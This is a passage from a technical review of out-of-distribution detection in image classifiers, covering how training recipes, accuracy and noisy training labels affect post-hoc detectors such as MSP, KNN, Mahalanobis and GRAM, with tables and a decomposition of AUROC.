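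Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture that differed in one element of training. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, gave the largest improvement at most levels above 3. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped more at the easier levels, but that result is hard to interpret because the OOD classes come from the same database, so a pre-trained network may have already learned some of them as labelled classes. Vaze and colleagues raised this concern about their own vision transformer, which did not follow the trend of the other networks.

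Replacing MSP with the maximum logit made detection worse for most of the 525 classifiers but much better for some vision transformers, with a relative gain of 10.6% for the best of them. ODIN improved detection for most classifiers and worsened it for others. A ranking of classifiers based on one detector may therefore not hold for another.

Many of the OOD images in both ImageNet studies contain ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples and found such objects in 38.2% of the images from Galil and colleagues' collection and 53.4% of those from Vaze and colleagues' more distant set. For example, "orange tree" counted as OOD although "orange" is an ImageNet class. Such images penalise strong classifiers, so the true correlation between accuracy and OOD detection may be higher than the published one.

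### 56 versions of one network

Comparing many architectures does not show whether a more accurate network detects unfamiliar images better because of its design, its size or its training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) held design and size fixed in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained only on ImageNet, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each.

The checkpoints include one ordinary baseline, 15 networks trained adversarially, 22 trained with various image alterations, seven trained with contrastive or self-supervised methods, ten trained with improved recipes that combine several techniques, and one with random filters that stayed frozen during training. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, which makes it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. None of the training recipes was designed for OOD detection.

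The eight OOD sets include near-OOD and far-OOD images from OpenOOD, two datasets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken camera. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the adjustable detectors for every checkpoint, so poor results on the other networks can't be due to settings chosen for an ordinary one.

A selection from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* shows the pattern. AUROC is the average over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets:

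| Training of the ResNet-50 | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest version | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial, moderate version | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary baseline | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| SupCon | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

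Detection improves with accuracy up to the baseline's accuracy, above which the trend reverses. Of the 26 checkpoints more accurate than the baseline, only two, AugMix and AutoAugment, have a higher average AUROC. TorchVision 2, the most accurate checkpoint, is 4.7 points more accurate than the baseline, but its AUROC is 14.7 points lower.

The published correlations make this effect look much weaker. Krumpl and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.38 up to the baseline, −0.082 from the baseline upwards, and 0.04 overall. They call all three highly significant, but a correlation of 0.04 could not be highly significant with 56 data points. They must have treated each detector's result on each kind of OOD data as a separate point, so differences between detectors and between OOD sets blur the trend. Using the 56 averages in the supplement instead gives correlations of about 0.76 up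 to the baseline and −0.58 from there on, with the baseline counted in both groups.

Training recipes with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well they detect unfamiliar images. SupCon, MixUp and AugMix lie within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy, yet their AUROCs span almost 11 points. The recipes A2 and A1h, both from the timm library of image models, differ by 0.3 points of accuracy and 11 points of AUROC. Even the figure of −0.58 therefore doesn't mean that higher accuracy itself worsens detection, and accuracy is a poor guide to which recipes do.

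Part of the pattern relates to how the training recipes treat labels. AugMix and AutoAugment alter the training images but leave the labels unchanged. The other label-preserving recipes that beat the baseline's accuracy stayed within two points of its AUROC. MixUp, which blends two images and their labels so that a picture might be labeled 70% cat and 30% truck, lost 4.9 points of AUROC. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label accordingly, lost 9.4 points. But RegMixup, which uses blended images as an additional training signal, lost less than one point.

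SupCon pulls images of one class together in feature space, the kind of training that had helped KNN in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Some detectors may still work well with SupCon, even though its average over 21 detectors is poor.

### Which detectors lose, and why

As classifier accuracy rises to the baseline, detection improves steeply with MSP and modestly with KNN. Above the baseline, detection worsens most with ReAct and SCALE. ReAct caps unusually large feature values and SCALE rescales the features, and both then compute an energy score. GRAM, which compares statistics of features from several layers with those of the training images, barely worsens.

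Krumpl and colleagues conclude that detectors relying on the classifier's output or on particular feature values decline more than those based on distances or statistics. Their results for individual detectors only partly support this. Among the output-based detectors, GEN, a form of entropy computed from the class probabilities, barely declines, and KLM, which compares the probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, doesn't decline at all. But KLM is among the weaker detectors on average, so its stability is of limited use.

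To find out what the recipes do to the network, they compared the baseline with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, which combines those two with label smoothing and other techniques. The OOD images here come from iNaturalist. FPR95 is presumably in OpenOOD's version, with OOD images as the positive class:

| Training | ID accuracy | Average feature length, baseline = 100 | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
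|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 100 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 76 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 48 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 34 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct outperforms the maximum logit by 14 points on the baseline but trails it by 11 on TorchVision 2. It was designed around a pattern in ordinary networks, where average feature values are nearly constant for ID images but lower and more variable for OOD images. That pattern weakens from row to row. TorchVision 2 also increases the share of near-zero features more than a hundredfold.

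The column of feature lengths shows that every gain in accuracy comes with shorter features for familiar images. In their explanation, Vaze and colleagues expected stronger classifiers to have longer ones. The training targets are a likely reason for the difference. When the target is 100% for one class, the loss keeps falling as that class's logit grows, so training keeps lengthening the features. When the target is 70% cat and 30% truck, the loss rises again once the cat logit gets too far ahead. Accuracy can then improve without the growth in length that made the maximum logit useful.

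Softer targets can't fully explain the result, because label smoothing also softens targets, and on TinyImageNet it produced the largest AUROC gain of any single step after the second row. The two results differ in network, number of classes and the other techniques used, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Calibration, the other explanation, also explains little of the difference in AUROC. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 3.6 points for the baseline and 41.3 for TorchVision 2, so a more accurate classifier can be far worse calibrated. But the timm D recipe has a gap of only 3.0 points and an AUROC of just 83.5%. Over all checkpoints, the correlation between this gap and AUROC is a weak −0.17, and adversarial training accounts for nearly all of it.

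Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of OOD data accounts for 34%. The particular pairing of checkpoint and detector accounts for 21%, more than the checkpoint alone (10%) and the detector alone (7%) combined. Without the near-OOD images, on which most detectors do badly, the pairing's share rises to about a third. A benchmark with a single classifier can't measure these shares, and it will favour detectors that happen to suit that classifier.

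Despite its losses, SCALE has the best average rank over the 56 checkpoints, at 5.2 out of 21. GRAM is second at 6.5, with more consistent results. SCALE is a reasonable choice for an ordinary ResNet-50, but GRAM looks safer for a network whose training recipe is unknown or heavily tuned.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies found that detection improves as accuracy rises from that of an undertrained network towards that of a properly trained ordinary one. Vaze and colleagues started from a plainly undertrained network on TinyImageNet, and Krumpl and colleagues saw the same improvement in this range. The turning point at 76% accuracy is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and should not be carried over to other tasks. Ordinary training of this network reaches roughly that accuracy, and further gains have to come from techniques that may reshape the features.

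The studies also differ in what they vary. When Vaze and colleagues moved to a deeper ResNet, or Galil and colleagues compared hundreds of architectures, much of the added accuracy came from the network's design or capacity. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training recipe. A larger network may well improve detection while a newer recipe for the same network harms it, and a correlation across networks that differ in both size and recipe will combine the two effects. As a check, Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, though four networks are too few to settle the question for transformers.

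Krumpl and colleagues object that earlier positive findings came from studies that also changed the architecture and used few detectors. This objection applies well to the 525 classifiers, but less well to the TinyImageNet experiment, which kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training. AUROC still rose by 13 points in that experiment before any networks were combined.

Studies could reach different answers just because they test different detectors. The two earlier studies relied mainly on MSP and the maximum logit. An average over 21 detectors includes several, such as ReAct and SCALE, that were developed on ordinary networks and whose performance can drop the most on other networks. A different mix of detectors would make the decline in the average steeper or shallower.

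ID objects among the OOD images are a less likely reason for the decline. Krumpl and colleagues used SSB-hard and Textures, which contain such objects, but the decline also appears on the synthetic images, and the large losses in the table above occurred on iNaturalist, which has few ID objects.

### Classifiers made worse by wrong labels

None of the three studies includes a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Their weaker classifiers are weak because of short training, a modest architecture, adversarial training or unusual images. Krumpl and colleagues note that the rising part of their curve agrees with what Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found for label noise, but the two results could have different causes.

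Their checkpoints show how much the cause of a classifier's errors can matter for detection. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures repainted in artificial styles has an accuracy of 60.2% and an average AUROC of 84.7%. One with strong adversarial training is more accurate, at 62.9%, but its average AUROC is only 79.9%. The network with frozen random filters has an accuracy of 74.9% and an AUROC of 79.8%, nine points below that of a network with almost the same accuracy trained on optically blurred images. Wrong labels are another cause of errors, and their effect could differ from all of these.

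## What wrong training labels did to 20 detectors on 396 classifiers

Even a small share of wrong training labels makes post-hoc detection worse. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 9% of the labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points. Output-based detectors generally lost more than feature-based ones. The size of the drop depended on both the number and the pattern of wrong labels.

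### The experiment

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches and combines them with fully connected layers, and a compact transformer designed for small datasets. They trained each network on 22 sets of labels, using three random seeds for each set, and kept an early checkpoint and the last one from every run, giving 3 × 22 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers.

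| ID dataset | Classes | Training images | Share of wrong labels in the noisy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 9%, 17%, 40% |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 20 | 50,000 | 26% |
| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 100 | 50,000 | 40% |
| Clothing1M | 14 | 24,637 | 38% |

The two versions of CIFAR-100 contain the same images. Mistaking an oak for a maple is an error only with the fine classes, because the broad classes count both as trees.

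The 22 label sets are four clean sets, six noisy sets labeled by annotators or, for Clothing1M, by a keyword program, and two synthetic copies of each noisy set. One copy has uniform noise and the other has class-conditional noise, both at the original noise rate. Images and training settings stay the same throughout, so any difference between a clean and a noisy classifier comes from the training labels or from chance.

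The test labels are always clean. Choosing the early checkpoint also required clean labels (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 7,465 for Clothing1M), which someone with an unreliable dataset may not have.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the same OOD images for every classifier, so they needed images that overlap with none of the ID datasets. They left out Places365 because its scenes often contain people, who also appear in CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M. They used seven test sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, satellite images (EuroSAT), food, household products such as kettles and staplers, and six ImageNet classes including obelisks and trilobites. They tuned the detectors that have adjustable settings on six other ImageNet classes. The main results give the median AUROC over the seven test sets.

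Most of the 20 detectors run as OpenOOD implements them, but GRAM performed so poorly in that version that the researchers rewrote it from the original code. They also changed MDSEnsemble, which adds up Mahalanobis scores from several layers, to use every layer instead of only the first.

All 396 classifiers had standard training. Noise-robust training came later, in work such as *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025).

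### How far detection fell

The drop of more than five points at 9% noise is a median over all detectors and classifiers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list the highest AUROC that each detector reached on each label set. Here are five of the 20, with noisy labels from annotators or, for Clothing1M, from the keyword program:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 fine, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
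|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 82.5% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 89.9% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| KNN | 93.6% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 92.4% | 86.7% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

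On CIFAR-10, much of the drop in detection performance occurred at low rates of label noise. MSP lost about six points as noise rose from 0% to 9%, and fewer than three more as it rose to 40%. Energy, Mahalanobis and GRAM showed the same pattern, while KNN declined more evenly.

On CIFAR-100 with fine classes, one of the harder datasets, 16 of the 20 detectors reached an AUROC of 80% with clean labels, but none did with the annotators' labels. On the broad classes, where 26% of the annotators' labels were wrong, only GRAM reached 80%, and only just.

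Only GRAM, KNN, Mahalanobis, MDSEnsemble and ViM reached 90% on any noisy label set. All five at least partly compare an input's features with those of the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that such detectors cope better because they depend less on the classifier's prediction and more on what the image looks like. SHE also uses features but did worse than the other feature-based detectors. The researchers attribute this to its reliance on a single mean per class, computed only from images that the classifier gets right. There may be few such images if the classifier is inaccurate.

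### The best of 18 classifiers

Each figure in the table is the highest among 18 classifiers, which cover three architectures, three seeds and two checkpoints. That classifier was selected using the OOD test results, separately for each detector and label set, whereas a user would have one classifier and no such results.

Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 85% on all 18 classifiers, while another reaches 90% on one and 60% on the other 17. The second would rank higher in a table of best results, although the first is the better choice for almost any classifier. Luck also affects the maximum. Energy's best AUROC was 84.9% with 9% wrong labels and 89.9% with 17%, and Mahalanobis also did better with 17%, although the extra wrong labels probably didn't help.

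Reporting the best result benefits GRAM and MDSEnsemble most. Both did well on ResNet-18, but on MLP-Mixer and the compact transformer they often fell below 50%, meaning OOD images tended to score higher than ID images. Six of the 18 classifiers for each label set are ResNet-18s, so a method can have a good best result and still do poorly on the other 12. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not say whether the layer types, the number of features or something else was responsible. The experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, in which GRAM was unusually stable across 56 training recipes, used only ResNet-50s, so GRAM's good results in both studies come from closely related networks.

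Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the architecture also clearly affected plain Mahalanobis, but not the detectors that use logits or probabilities.

Taking the median over seven OOD sets also favours some detectors, because it ignores how badly a detector does on its three worst sets. In the supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeat the table with the mean. MDSEnsemble drops from fourth place to 13th, GRAM from first to fourth, and Mahalanobis takes the lead. With 40% human noise on CIFAR-10, GRAM scores 88.6% by the median but 80.3% by the mean, while Mahalanobis scores 86.7% and 87.1%. The scores of GRAM and MDSEnsemble vary especially widely between OOD sets, and MDSEnsemble does well only on far-OOD images.

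KNN has fewer of these problems than GRAM. It ranks fifth by the median and third by the mean, and the supplement does not list it among the detectors that clearly depend on architecture. It looks like the safer choice for a classifier with doubtful labels and an unusual architecture.

The household products and ImageNet classes were the hardest OOD sets, while digits, house numbers and satellite images were usually easier. Label noise tended to reduce AUROC more on the easier sets, which narrowed the gap between easy and hard sets. A small drop on a hard set may therefore mean only that the detector already performed poorly there.

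### Higher scores with wrong labels

Some feature-based detectors did better on Clothing1M with wrong labels than with clean ones. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the best AUROC by the median over OOD sets and the second is the best by the mean:

| Detector | Clean | Keyword program | Class-conditional | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.6% / 76.4% | 66.0% / 66.8% | 72.4% / 74.3% | 73.9% / 70.7% |
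| KNN | 85.3% / 84.5% | 85.5% / 84.8% | 84.6% / 87.9% | 80.9% / 83.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 87.1% / 85.0% | 91.0% / 87.6% | 88.6% / 87.9% | 92.4% / 89.0% |
| GRAM | 91.0% / 87.6% | 89.1% / 82.7% | 94.7% / 86.5% | 95.4% / 86.3% |
| MDSEnsemble | 95.4% / 91.3% | 95.4% / 91.3% | 95.8% / 91.5% | 95.7% / 91.6% |

Mahalanobis improved with all three kinds of noise, by both median and mean. With synthetic noise, GRAM gained about four points by the median but lost slightly by the mean. MDSEnsemble hardly changed.

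MDSEnsemble may be stable because it also uses features from early layers. These layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so their features probably depend less on the labels than those of the last layer. Several of the OOD sets differ from product photographs in these properties. Some also have very small images, which must be enlarged to the size of the clothing photographs, and the resulting blur might make them easier to detect. Neither point explains why Mahalanobis improves, since it uses only the last layer's features. Its gain could be partly due to chance, as there were 18 classifiers to choose from, so there is no good reason to conclude that wrong labels help it.

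### Why uniform noise does the most damage

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that, for a given dataset and noise rate, classifiers were similarly accurate whether the label noise was human, class-conditional or uniform. But OOD detection tended to be worst with uniform noise and best with human noise.

Averaging the best results over the six matched groups of label sets shows which detectors this affects. Clean CIFAR-10 counts three times in the first column, once for each of its noise rates:

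| Detector | Clean | Annotators or keyword program | Class-conditional | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.3% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| Energy | 87.2% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| KNN | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.3% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| GRAM | 89.9% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 87.7% |

Uniform noise harmed Energy by far the most and MSP only a little. For Mahalanobis and GRAM, it was slightly less harmful than the original noise. These comparisons use only the best results, whereas the claim that uniform noise is worst is based on all the classifiers together.

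Accuracy can stay the same because the classifier predicts only the most probable label. In the invented training set of cats, dogs and trucks, "cat" remains the most common label for cat images under both kinds of noise.

The logits change more. On Clothing1M, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the median and spread of the maximum logit for ID and OOD images. On ID images, both were low under uniform noise and higher under class-conditional noise and the keyword program's labels. They reason that randomly scattered errors give the classifier no way to learn which images or classes to be unsure about, so it becomes less confident about all of them. If the errors are concentrated in certain classes or kinds of image, it can stay confident about the rest.

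The invented training set allows a rough calculation of this effect. Suppose that the classifier learns the label frequencies exactly and gives them as its probabilities. Suppose also that the logits for each image average zero, which is reasonable because each training step raises one logit by as much as it lowers the others in total. The probabilities then determine the maximum logit:

$$z_{\max} = \log p_{\max} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c$$

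Here $C$ is the number of classes, three in this case.

| Image | Noise | Probabilities, largest first | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog or truck | Uniform | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Cat or dog | Class-conditional | 72%, 27%, 1% | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| Truck | Class-conditional | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.96 | 2.58 |

If the classifier gave all three classes equal probability for an unfamiliar image, the three logits would be zero. The maximum logit of every familiar image is closer to zero under uniform noise than under class-conditional noise. This is true even for cats and dogs, whose labels are less reliable under class-conditional noise, because the classifier trained on those labels gives "truck" a very low probability. The energy score behaves the same way.

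MSP averages 0.80 under both kinds of noise, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a large difference. This matches the results, in which replacing the original noise with uniform noise lowered energy's performance by about five points and MSP's by only one. Real networks also memorise some individual labels and seldom give unfamiliar images equal logits, so the calculation shows a tendency but not the size of the effect.

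The results differ by dataset. On CIFAR-100 with fine classes, uniform noise gave the lowest best result for 17 of the 20 detectors, all except GRAM, MDSEnsemble and ViM. On Clothing1M, the keyword program's labels gave the lowest best result for 13 of the 20, though this reversal depends on how the results are averaged. For the energy detector, the medians for the keyword labels and uniform noise are nearly equal, at 76.3% and 76.6%, but the mean is eight points better with the keyword labels.

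Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend testing new detectors with uniform label noise, since anyone can add it to any labelled dataset and it shows roughly how badly a detector can perform. This is sensible for output-based detectors. For feature-based ones, the Clothing1M results suggest that the test should also include class-conditional noise or real wrong labels.

### Stopping early and adjusting the scores

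Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared pairs of options using a statistic called almost stochastic order, which runs from 0 to 1. A value below 0.5 means that the first option usually beats the second, and lower values are stronger evidence of this.

The early checkpoint gave better OOD detection than the last one for almost all detectors. Since early stopping also helps accuracy, someone with a clean validation set can use one checkpoint for both purposes. Wrong labels still hurt detection, though, and with early stopping AUROC could fall faster for each point of accuracy lost to them.

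Adjusting the softmax was less useful. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before computing the probabilities. The toy logits of 6, 3 and 1 give an MSP of 94.7% at $T = 1$ and 42.6% at $T = 10$. The predicted class never changes, but the ranking of images can. For large $T$, the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{MSP}} \approx \frac{1}{C} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{C\,T}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. A high temperature thus ranks images by how far their largest logit exceeds the average, which is close to ranking them by the maximum logit.

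The usual choice of $T$ is the value that makes the correct labels of the validation images most probable. With noisy training labels, this made OOD detection worse than plain MSP (a value of 0.15 in favour of MSP). On classifiers trained with synthetic noise, the results were sometimes very poor even at low noise rates. This method only improves calibration on ID images, so there was little reason to expect it to help with OOD images. Choosing $T$ to separate ID from OOD validation images beat plain MSP reliably (0.05), but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues considered the gain too small to matter in practice.

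ODIN combines a temperature with input perturbation, a tiny change to the image in the direction that raises its MSP. The change is meant to affect familiar images more strongly than unfamiliar ones. To test perturbation alone, the researchers fixed $T$ at 1 and used automatic tuning to select among five strengths, including zero. Tuning selected zero more often as the noise rate rose. Perturbation also needs extra computation for every image, so there is little reason to use it with a classifier trained on noisy labels.

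Some detectors, such as ReAct and DICE, change the features or weights before computing an energy score. DICE keeps only the strongest contributions to each logit. ReAct and DICE looked the most promising of the logit-based detectors, mainly because they were somewhat better at telling ID errors from OOD images. DICE ranked seventh and ReAct eighth in the table of best results, behind six detectors that use distances or feature statistics.

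### A few clean labels or many noisy ones

Six of the detectors need class labels at set-up: Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, MDSEnsemble, GRAM, OpenMax and SHE. The noisy training set provides many labelled images, and the clean validation set provides far fewer. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried both:

| Detector | Better labels for set-up | Statistic in favour of that choice |
|---|---|---|
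| Mahalanobis | Noisy training labels | 0.19 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Noisy training labels | 0 |
| OpenMax | Noisy training labels | 0 |
| GRAM | Clean validation labels | 0.23 |
| SHE | No significant difference | – |

They concluded that quantity often matters more than quality, even when over 30% of the training labels are wrong, which is encouraging for anyone without clean labels to spare.

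The sizes of the training and validation sets make the result for Mahalanobis less surprising. On CIFAR-100 with fine classes, the validation set has about ten images per class, while the training set has 500, of which about 300 are correctly labelled. The covariance matrix for the 512 features of a ResNet-18 has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 1,000 images. Uniform label noise pulls the class means together, but evenly, so they keep their relative positions.

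GRAM is different because it stores a range of values for each class. One odd image barely changes a mean over 500 images, but it can widen a range and make the detector accept more OOD inputs. This may be why GRAM did slightly better with the clean labels.

OpenMax computes its statistics only from images whose predicted class matches their label. On a noisy training set, this excludes many mislabelled images, provided the network hasn't memorised the wrong labels. That could partly explain why OpenMax worked better with the larger set.

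### Networks with pre-training

All 396 classifiers were trained from scratch, and most of the OOD images looked quite unlike the training data. In practice, developers often start from a network pre-trained on a large dataset, and OOD images may closely resemble the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues so also tested ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained these networks further on half of the classes in a bird species dataset and in an aircraft model dataset. The remaining species and models served as OOD classes, in three groups of increasing difficulty.

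No human noisy labels were available for these datasets, so the study used uniform label noise at rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. It trained with three seeds, kept two checkpoints per run, and ran all 20 detectors. AUROC moved towards 50% as the noise rate rose. The harder groups also lowered AUROC, and the two effects combined, so the results were worst when noisy labels occurred together with very similar OOD classes.

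Pre-training on ImageNet therefore did not protect the detectors. The test can't show whether pre-training reduced the damage, because it didn't include the same networks trained from scratch. It also updated the whole network on the noisy labels, which could have distorted the pre-trained features.

Freezing the features avoids that. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) compared a fully retrained network with two classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One, a linear probe, keeps the image features frozen and trains only a new final layer. The other, zero-shot CLIP, uses no training labels and instead compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

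The retrained network was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The noisy training labels were the human ones for CIFAR-100, about 40% of which are wrong, and the detector was MSP:

| Classifier | ID accuracy, clean → noisy | AUROC on CIFAR-10 images | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-18 | 83.3% → 62.2% | 83.2% → 71.6% | 81.3% → 81.4% |
| CLIP, linear probe | 80.0% → 71.2% | 79.9% → 74.6% | 93.3% → 92.8% |
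| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.5%, unaffected | 74.0%, unaffected | 82.2%, unaffected |
| All three combined | 86.2% → 74.6% | 84.3% → 78.0% | 93.8% → 92.5% |

When trained on wrong labels, the linear probe lost less than half as much accuracy as the retrained ResNet-18, and less than half as much AUROC on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set. On house numbers, neither classifier lost more than a point of AUROC.

The linear probe's advantage in detection does not hold for every OOD set. With the entropy of the probabilities as the score, the noisy linear probe averaged 76.9% in detection over all the OOD sets in the paper, and the noisy ResNet-18 averaged 77.9%. The linear probe was nine points more accurate at classification, so frozen features protected accuracy much better than detection.

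COOkeD, the combination in the last row, averages the class probabilities of the three classifiers and computes the OOD score from the result. With noisy labels it averaged 84.0% over the OOD sets, six points more than the ResNet-18 alone. The wrong labels can't affect zero-shot CLIP's predictions, but detection can improve as much without them. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pre-trained and then retrained on the noisy labels, averaged 85.1% when combined. Their accuracy was only 66.8%, compared with 74.6% for COOkeD, so adding CLIP mainly improved classification here.

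A larger CLIP model improved COOkeD's results, but noisy labels still lowered them. With the largest model tested, its AUROC on Places365 scenes was 92.3% with clean labels and 84.6% with noisy ones. Zero-shot CLIP also works less well on images unlike those it was trained on. On satellite images, its AUROC for unfamiliar types of land use was 72.5%, compared with 94.9% for a ResNet-18 retrained on such images with clean labels.

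In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) examined the effect of wrong labels by training small classifiers on frozen features of medical images from three pre-trained networks. They did not test OOD detection. Wrong labels can't change frozen features, but they can change statistics computed from the labels. With 40% wrong labels, the average distance between features within a labelled class rose by only 2.4%, from 26.32 to 26.95, while the distance between classes fell from 10.88 to 4.45.

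These figures suggest that, with frozen features, KNN would give the same scores whether the labels were clean or noisy, because it uses only the features. Label errors would still affect Mahalanobis through its class statistics. KNN's performance would still depend on how well the pre-trained features separate the familiar classes from everything else.

The medical data are also an exception to the finding that accuracy hardly depends on the kind of noise. Li and Wang used skin-lesion photographs, with about 54 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Accuracy averaged equally over the classes was 68.4% with clean labels. It fell to 53.6% when 40% of the labels were swapped for those of similar conditions, and to 45.4% with uniform noise at the same rate. With uniform noise, mislabelled images from the largest class can outnumber the correctly labelled images of a rare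 one. This problem does not arise in the CIFAR datasets, whose classes are all the same size.

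## Why classification mistakes are confused with unfamiliar images

Misclassified ID images usually have low OOD scores, as do images from unfamiliar classes, so most detectors can barely distinguish the two. AUROC therefore falls when the classifier makes more mistakes, even if the scores of correctly classified images are as good as before. This accounts for much of the link between accuracy and detection performance, and helps explain why some feature-based detectors depend less on accuracy.

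### AUROC as a weighted average

AUROC compares a random ID image with a random OOD image. With probability $a$, the classifier's accuracy, the random ID image is one that the classifier gets right. With probability $1-a$, it is an ID error. AUROC is therefore a weighted average of two others:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{error}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from the OOD images, and $A_{\text{error}}$ is the AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from the same OOD images.

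We can check this with the ten toy scores used earlier to introduce AUROC. The four correctly classified ID images outscored the OOD images in 19 of 20 pairs, or 95%, and the one misclassified ID image outscored them in 2 of 5, or 40%. Accuracy was 80%, so AUROC should be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, which matches the direct count of 21 out of 25 pairs.

Now suppose that a detector separates correctly classified images from OOD images well but does no better than chance on ID errors:

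| Classifier | Accuracy | $A_{\text{correct}}$ | $A_{\text{error}}$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 93% | 50% | 90.9% |
| More mistakes | 60% | 93% | 50% | 75.8% |
| More mistakes, and worse scores for correct images | 60% | 85% | 50% | 71.0% |

AUROC falls by 15 points from the classifier's additional mistakes alone. If the scores of the images it still classifies correctly also become less distinctive, AUROC falls by another 5 points. A researcher who measures only the overall AUROC sees a 20-point loss and can't tell how much each cause contributed.

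How much of the drop each cause accounts for depends on which is applied first. If $A_{\text{correct}}$ falls to 85% while accuracy is still 95%, that step accounts for about eight points and the extra mistakes then account for about 12. Images also move from one group to the other as a classifier gets worse, which can change both averages even if no score changes. The identity is exact, but it doesn't explain why any image gets the score it does.

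If the two split AUROCs stay fixed, each point of accuracy changes the overall AUROC by one hundredth of the gap between them. In the example, the gap is 43 points, so each point of accuracy changes the overall AUROC by 0.43 points. The gap can't exceed 100 points, so a point of accuracy can never change the overall AUROC by more than one point.

This limit helps interpret two results from the earlier comparisons of accurate classifiers. Label smoothing on TinyImageNet added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC, so at least 2.9 points of the AUROC gain must have come from better scores. The TorchVision 2 checkpoint gained accuracy but lost 14.7 points of AUROC. Fewer mistakes should, if anything, have raised AUROC, so worse scores must account for the whole loss.

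Classification mistakes can also limit the highest possible AUROC. If $A_{\text{error}}$ is 50% and accuracy is 60%, AUROC can't exceed 80%, even if every correctly classified image scores higher than every OOD image.

### The split results for 20 detectors

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured both parts of the average for their 20 detectors on the 396 classifiers from the previous section. For MSP, the median $A_{\text{error}}$ was around 50%, meaning that MSP typically did no better than chance at telling the classifier's mistakes from images of unfamiliar things.

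Only GRAM, Mahalanobis, ViM and MDSEnsemble had a median of at least 60%. None of the other 16 detectors had a median above 55%. Even 60% is weak, since it means an OOD image scores higher than an ID error four times out of ten.

More accurate classifiers didn't make it much easier for detectors to tell classification mistakes from OOD images. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and $A_{\text{error}}$ was below 0.2 for every detector. An accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the detector confuses the remaining ones with OOD images about as often. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore object to the claim that better classifiers are enough to improve post-hoc detection. Better classifiers can raise the overall AUROC, but partly because they leave fewer ID errors in the test.

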